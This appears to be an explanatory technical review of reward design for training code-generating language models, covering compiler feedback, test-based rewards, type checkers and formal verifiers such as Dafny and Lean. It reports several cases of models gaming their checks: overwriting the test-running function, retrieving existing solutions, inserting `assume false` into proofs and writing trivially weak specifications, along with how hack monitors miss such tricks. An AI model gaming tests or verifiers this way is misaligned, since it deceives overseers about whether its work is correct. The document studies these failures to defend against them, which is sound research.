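Jain and colleagues decided against relying on the compiler alone because "many ridiculous programs compile", and they expected that a model could learn to avoid errors by ending the program immediately. Such a program scores poorly with the second model because it looks nothing like the reference. In their experiments on Java, RLCF made programs more likely to compile and give the right output on tests, and it often let a model match others two to eight times its size.

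Checking how closely generated code resembles existing code is still a poor substitute for running tests. The version of `longest` that returns the shortest word differs from the correct one by a single character, so a judge that scores resemblance would struggle to distinguish them. RLCF is most useful when a trainer has plenty of existing code but no way to run it.

Training rewards commonly combine signals in a fixed weighted sum. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025, gives PPOCoder as an example and calls such sums fragile because a signal that varies on every program can outweigh a test result that rarely changes. It recommends against any sum in which another signal can make up for failed tests. One alternative it cites, Posterior-GRPO, rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting program passes the tests.

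The survey also recommends reporting how results change with the weights, and measuring each part of a reward by its effect on the final task instead of on the total reward. It found that few papers state how they put different signals on the same scale. By these standards, REAL does well to compare the parts of its reward, but it doesn't compare different weights, so it is unclear how close the equal-weight sum came to rewarding stubs.

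### Penalties and screening when the checker is sometimes wrong

When the checker rejects a correct program, a penalty can train the model to avoid that program, while screening only excludes it from training. Suppose four of eight programs pass all the tests, the other four pass none, and the checker rejects only one program, which is correct. A penalty of 1 reduces that program's reward to 0, the same as the four failures, and all five get an advantage of −0.77. Screening removes the rejected program, and of the seven that remain, the three correct ones get +1.15 and the four failures get −0.87.

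Screening also has a weakness when a tool is supposed to catch hacks. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems and left a loophole that let a solution replace the function that ran the tests. The model exploited the loophole in 0.09% of its answers before this training and in about 79% after 200 training steps without countermeasures. The researchers then added monitors of varying accuracy and either reduced the reward for flagged answers or left those answers out of the update.

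Both methods worked with a perfect monitor, though 0.9% of answers still exploited the loophole under screening, compared with almost none under the penalty. With less accurate monitors, the penalty was better at preventing hacks, but screening better preserved the model's ability to solve problems. At equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). However, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

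Part of the reason is that screening removes hacks from the update without penalizing them. Answers that tried to replace the test function but were also correct stayed in the update and reinforced the habit. When a monitor screened out more than half of a batch, the few hacks it had missed also carried more weight. The experiment used one small model and one loophole, with three runs per setting, so the size of these differences may not hold in other training.

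A type checker is a different kind of monitor because it accepts a stub like `return 0.0`. Penalizing or screening out the programs it rejects would not remove that stub, so the tests have to. The trade-off over false alarms still applies. If the checker rejects many correct programs, as mypy did before REAL's training, a penalty pushes the model strongly away from its usual way of writing code. That can be the aim when the programs are rejected for missing annotations that the model can easily add. If the rejections come from a limitation of the checker, screening does less harm than a penalty. But if the checker rejects nearly every correct solution to a task, screening removes that task's good examples from training.

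Penalties suit faults that a tool can recognise with few false alarms, such as an ignore comment or a change to the checker's settings. The penalty has to be large enough to allow for the cases the tool misses. Suppose an honest failure earns 0, a hack earns 1 if the tool misses it and −λ if the tool catches it, and the tool catches a share *q* of hacks. The hack does not pay on average only if

λ > (1 − *q*) / *q*

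If the tool catches 90% of hacks, the penalty λ has to be more than 0.11. If it catches half, λ has to be more than 1, and each false alarm then takes away a correct program's whole reward or more. Improving the detector therefore helps more than raising the penalty. These thresholds hold only on average. If the tool misses the only hack in a group, that hack gets full credit, however large the penalty is.

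### What coding agents train on now, and where tests fail

Coding agents work on whole software projects, and their training relies mainly on running tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four kinds of reward for the Qwen models: tests for ordinary programming tasks, an automatic judge that operates web pages, feedback from users, and an agent that inspects large pieces of work. None of these is a type checker, although a project's own build and test commands may well run one.

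The tasks with tests come from changes to projects on GitHub. An automated pipeline separates each change into the fix and its tests, and restores the project to its earlier state. It keeps a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This shows that the tests can detect the original fix, but not that they match the task description. Some tests in the team's examples check something unrelated to the description, or require an output that reproduces a typo in the original code. These tests falsely reject a model that solves the task as described.

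The team built an agent to find such tasks before training. It recognised unclear instructions well but was less good at judging whether the tests fit them, where its best F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 81%. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. So when no program passes a task's tests, the problem may be bad tests rather than a hard task, and relaxing the gate there would reward programs only for their types.

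A program can also pass tests for the wrong reasons. In one set of training runs, the model retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of its attempts, and 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of attempts overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, probably because the team had already blocked the easiest ways to tamper.

To discourage these shortcuts, the team used a monitor that reads the whole record of an attempt, including its commands and network requests, and penalizes the tokens involved in a shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the first two.

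| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Pass with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Pass in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model looks almost eight points worse on the tests alone, but twenty points better by the monitor's count. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it does not recognise. Updating the list makes this less likely, but only an oracle not used in training could determine whether it happened.

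The team's work on web pages gives a reason to prefer signals from running code. When a judge scored the source code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Training with a judge that clicked through the finished page gave better results on new tasks, and code length stayed stable. Longer code is less likely to raise a score from a type checker than one from a language model, but neither a type checker nor the first judge interacts with the running program.

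### How well detectors catch hacks

A language model that reads a program can, in principle, catch a stub that satisfies the type checker and slips past weak tests. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 conversations in which an agent works on code. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The agent works honestly in 249 of them, and the rest contain hacks of 54 types.

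The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. By Deshpande and colleagues' definition, the 63% is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest records, although they describe it as the share of hacks detected. A coin flip would score about 50% on all 517 records, so GPT-5.2 apparently did no better than chance on single records. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no honest records when it saw them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. A detector like that would rarely penalise good programs, but by the formula above, the penalty would have to be very large to remove the incentive to hack.

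Comparing records suits GRPO, which already samples several answers to each prompt, so a trainer could give the detector the whole group. In TRACE, the records in a group came from different tasks, so eight versions of one function might be easier to compare. The detectors also did better when most records in the group contained no hack. That is a problem late in training, when a successful hack may appear in nearly every answer, leaving few answers without it for comparison.

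Detectors were better at naming mechanical hacks, such as changing a test, than hacks that depend on what the code is for. One of the 54 types of hack is "type hint gaming", which means adding complex annotations to make code look better without checking the values at run time. It belongs to the style manipulation category, where detectors scored at most about 0.4 for naming the right kind of hack, even when they had noticed that something was wrong. The hacks that a type checker is most likely to encourage are thus among those that these detectors identified worst, though the models date from January 2026 and newer ones may do better.

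## Richer types and specifications that make acceptance mean more

A more precise type would let a checker reject the `median` that always returns 0.0, without running any tests.

### Three types for a sorting function

The header below declares a sorting function in Dafny, a language whose built-in *verifier* tries to prove that a program meets its specification. `seq<int>` is a list of integers, and each `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, a property that the result must have for every input.

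```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

Without the two `ensures` lines, this is an ordinary type from list to list. It rejects a function that returns a number or a string but accepts one that returns its input unchanged.

The first `ensures` line requires the output to be in ascending order, which rules out functions that return the input unchanged or reversed. But a function that always returns the empty list, or always returns `[0]`, still passes because neither list has two elements in the wrong order.

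The second line requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same elements the same number of times. The empty list is now a valid output only for an empty input. If the line required only that both lists contain the same values, a function that drops duplicates would pass.

Suppose the input is `[3, 1, 2]` and we consider only output lists of up to three elements, each of which is 1, 2, or 3. The ordinary type allows all 40 such lists, the ordering condition allows 20, and the two conditions together allow only `[1, 2, 3]`.

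### From refinement types to program verifiers

A *refinement type* is an ordinary type with a condition on its values, such as "a list of integers in ascending order". Freeman and Pfenning introduced the idea for ML in 1991. A condition on a result is a postcondition, and a condition on an argument is a *precondition*, which the caller must meet. The non-empty list in the earlier hybrid checking example is a refinement type.

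*Extended static checking*, developed in the 1990s, uses an automatic theorem prover to look for errors that ordinary checkers leave to run time, such as an out-of-bounds array index. Its designers tolerated some missed errors so that programmers could write fewer annotations.

Program verifiers try to prove that a program meets its whole specification. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, turn a program and its specification into logical statements called *proof obligations* and pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof step by step and the tool checks it. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that covers all three, treats a verified program as a triple of code, specification and proof.

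In Dafny and Verus, the proof consists mostly of annotations in the code. The most important kind is the *loop invariant*, a property that holds before a loop starts and after each pass. A sort that inserts one element at a time needs an invariant like "the first `i` elements are in order, and the list still has its original elements".

### Correct programs without a proof

If a programmer deletes that invariant, the sort works exactly as before, but Dafny rejects it because the solver can no longer prove the postconditions. Incompleteness here means that the tool has not found a proof for a correct program. A stronger specification therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

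Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a close approximation of the false rejection rate in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. In one task, a model receives a correct program and its specification, with all the proof annotations removed, and has to write new ones. Every final rejection is therefore false, and the success rate is *r*, the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts.

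On DafnyBench, a set of human-written Dafny programs, *r* was 10.5% for an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, 67.4% for one with 35 billion, and 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. So *r* depends on the model's skill at writing proofs as well as on the verifier. It also depends on the specification. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real changes to Python projects and has specifications with a median length of 117 lines compared with 16, *r* was only 3.1% for the untrained 35-billion-parameter model.

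False rejections also occur when a model writes the code itself. In 165 of 1,589 attempts, the verifier rejected the model's program but accepted it after a second model rewrote only the proof annotations. It had accepted about 984 programs without any rewriting. It therefore rejected at least 14% of the implementations that met their specifications, and probably more, since the second model would not have found every proof.

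Acceptance is still much better evidence of correctness than it is with an ordinary type checker. If *r* is 67% and weak specifications let through 5% of wrong programs, acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 13. For Gemma-2-2B's TypeScript, acceptance by the compiler multiplied those odds by at most 1.15.

### Training on the verifier's report

Ma and colleagues reward partial proofs because GRPO provides no learning signal when every program in a group fails. Before training, they count the obligations that each specification creates. A program's base score is the weighted share of these that the verifier can prove, with postconditions weighted most heavily. Because the count is fixed in advance, a model cannot earn credit by adding easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`.

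They also guard against two ways of cheating. A model can change the specification, for example by deleting the permutation condition, or it can assume what it should prove. Verifiers have escape hatches for this. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the solver take a claim as true, and `assume false` makes any program verify, because everything follows from a false claim. An audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for such statements. The final scores fall into separate ranges:

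| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

The penalised behaviour does occur. In one logged attempt, no program could meet the specification. The model inferred this and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported every obligation as proved.

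The next table shows the share of DafnyBench test programs that the 35-billion-parameter model verified after different kinds of training. In annotation repair the model writes only the proof, and in code generation it also writes the code.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
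| Reward for partial proofs | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same test programs, which somewhat inflates all the trained results. This is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap in code generation. On annotation repair, the verdict-only reward did almost as well as the more detailed one.

A proof covers only the program that the verifier checks. In another experiment, the model had to fix a bug in a Python project and write a separate, verified program that captured the required behaviour. At the start of training, 76.1% of attempts included a fully verified program, but only 59.6% included a patch that passed the project's own tests. At least 16.5% of attempts therefore combined a valid proof with a failing patch.

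### Proofs of weak specifications

If nobody changes the specification and the proof is valid, a false acceptance can come only from the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, shows how training exploits weak specifications. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks adapted from the APPS programming problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but partly because some specifications required very little.

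One task's only postcondition was `result >= 0`, which the model met by returning 0. In another, the model had to calculate an area, but the specification included a helper function that already did so, and the model called it. That program is correct and should be accepted, but rewarding it teaches the model nothing about solving such problems. Tan calls both patterns *specification hacking*. Tan bases this diagnosis on five logged tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise in reward came from such cases.

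Tan then used a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 adapted from APPS. Some tasks were rejected only because they were too easy. With the same kind of training on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

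A larger model with up to four attempts per task did better, and the share of held-out tasks it verified rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7%, which appears to be the final result of the smaller model.)

The 2,334 tasks come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested how often existing models could write verified code from a specification. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of specifications that a model had translated from one language to another, and found a handful with trivial solutions. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others had been incomplete when people wrote them. Since Tan's filter later removed half of the Dafny tasks, the 82% probably includes some programs that verify without doing the intended task.

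### When the model writes the specification

The incentive to weaken a specification is strongest when the model writes the specification itself. The postcondition `ensures true` holds for every program. A precondition that no input can meet, such as `requires false`, has the same effect, because there are no inputs for which the program must be correct.

This happened even in an early system that did not change the model's weights. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. Translations that verified became examples in the prompts for the next round. When the researchers switched off their other filters, a single program with `assume(false)` was enough to make the model soon use the statement everywhere. After they blocked that statement, the model turned to trivial specifications and to rarely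 used features that allow endless loops.

*AlphaVerus* normally prevents this with three filters. The first searches for known escape hatches, and the second has a language model compare the translation with the original. The third tries to exploit the specification by having a model write the simplest programs it can, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of them verifies, the system discards the specification. This filter would reject a sorting specification that requires only an ordered result, and it would probably also have caught the `result >= 0` in Tan's data. It takes little enough compute to be practical for specifications written by people.

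*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports the same incentive in reinforcement learning. Its models receive a finished Dafny program and write the specification. When the reward depended only on compiling and verifying, a larger share of programs verified, but a smaller share had a specification at least as strong as the reference. The models had learned to leave out conditions that were hard to prove.

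Their remedy uses the verifier a second time, to compare the new specification with the reference. The model earns an extra reward if Dafny can prove two things:

- The new precondition allows every input that the reference precondition allows.
- For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

For the sorting function, requiring the output to be ordered does not imply that it is also a permutation of the input, so the weaker specification would not earn the extra reward. Adding this reward stopped the decline in quality, though slightly fewer programs verified.

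However, a reference specification can itself be weak, and the extra reward gives no incentive to improve on it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a specification by the wrong outputs it rejects. It runs the given program on some inputs and changes the outputs to create input-output pairs that the program can never produce. For sorting `[3, 1, 2]`, the wrong outputs might be `[]`, `[1, 2]`, `[1, 2, 2]` and `[3, 2, 1]`. The ordering condition rejects only the last, while the full specification rejects all four.

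A specification earns 0.05 if the program can be extracted from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. If it verifies, it can earn up to 0.50 more, depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Under this formula, a trivial specification such as `ensures true` would earn 0.50 and a serious attempt that fails to verify only 0.20, so Huang and colleagues set the reward for trivial specifications to zero.

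They compared this reward with one based on a reference specification, using a model with 7 billion parameters and programs from a source not used in training:

| Training | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.2% |
| Reference-based reward | 17.6% |
| Reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 24.3% |

The share of programs that verified on a single attempt also rose with the new reward but remained low, going from about 5.4% to 10.4%. In an experiment with a smaller model, removing the reward for verification raised the share of wrong outputs rejected to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write strict specifications that the verifier could not prove.

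Neither method works if the model writes both the program and the specification and there is nothing else to check them against. Suppose it writes a sorting function that always returns the empty list and adds the postcondition `ensures ys == []`. This specification verifies and excludes every output that the program cannot produce, so it would earn the full reward from Huang and colleagues' formula even though the program does not sort.

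### Statements that type-check in Lean and say the wrong thing

Someone has to write the specification to keep it out of the model's control, and this is slow. Yan and colleagues cite a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. An obvious shortcut is to have a separate model translate a plain-language description into a formal specification.

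Researchers have studied this most closely for mathematics in Lean, where a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. Type checking a complete proof shows that the statement is true. Type checking the statement alone shows only that it is well formed. Suppose a model has to translate "the square of every negative number is positive" and writes:

```lean
theorem square_pos (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 2 > 0
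```

This statement type-checks, but the natural numbers (`ℕ`) start from 0, so no `n` meets the condition. The theorem is easy to prove because it makes no claim about any number, and it would be just as easy to prove if the conclusion were `n ^ 2 = 7`.

The type-checking filter that Poiroux and colleagues used would keep this translation. They also released translations labelled as correct or incorrect, so that researchers can test other ways of judging translations.

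Newer systems add a separate check of the meaning. *Beyond the Library* (2026) sends each translated definition back and forth between the translator and a second model that judges whether it matches the original. Before accepting a proof, it also restores the original formal statement and compiles the result, in case the model that wrote the proof changed the statement. *MathlibLemma* (2026) rejects proofs that introduce new axioms or contain placeholders such as `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning in place of a missing proof.

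These last two checks are mechanical and reliable because they compare a proof with a fixed statement. Checking whether the statement matches the original description requires judgment, and a model doing it can make the same mistake as the translation. *MathAdv* (2026) has both a second language model and a human expert check each statement after it compiles. The same difficulty arises outside Lean and mathematics. According to *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verified code in Lean, writing accurate preconditions and postconditions takes the same understanding of the task in Dafny as in Lean.
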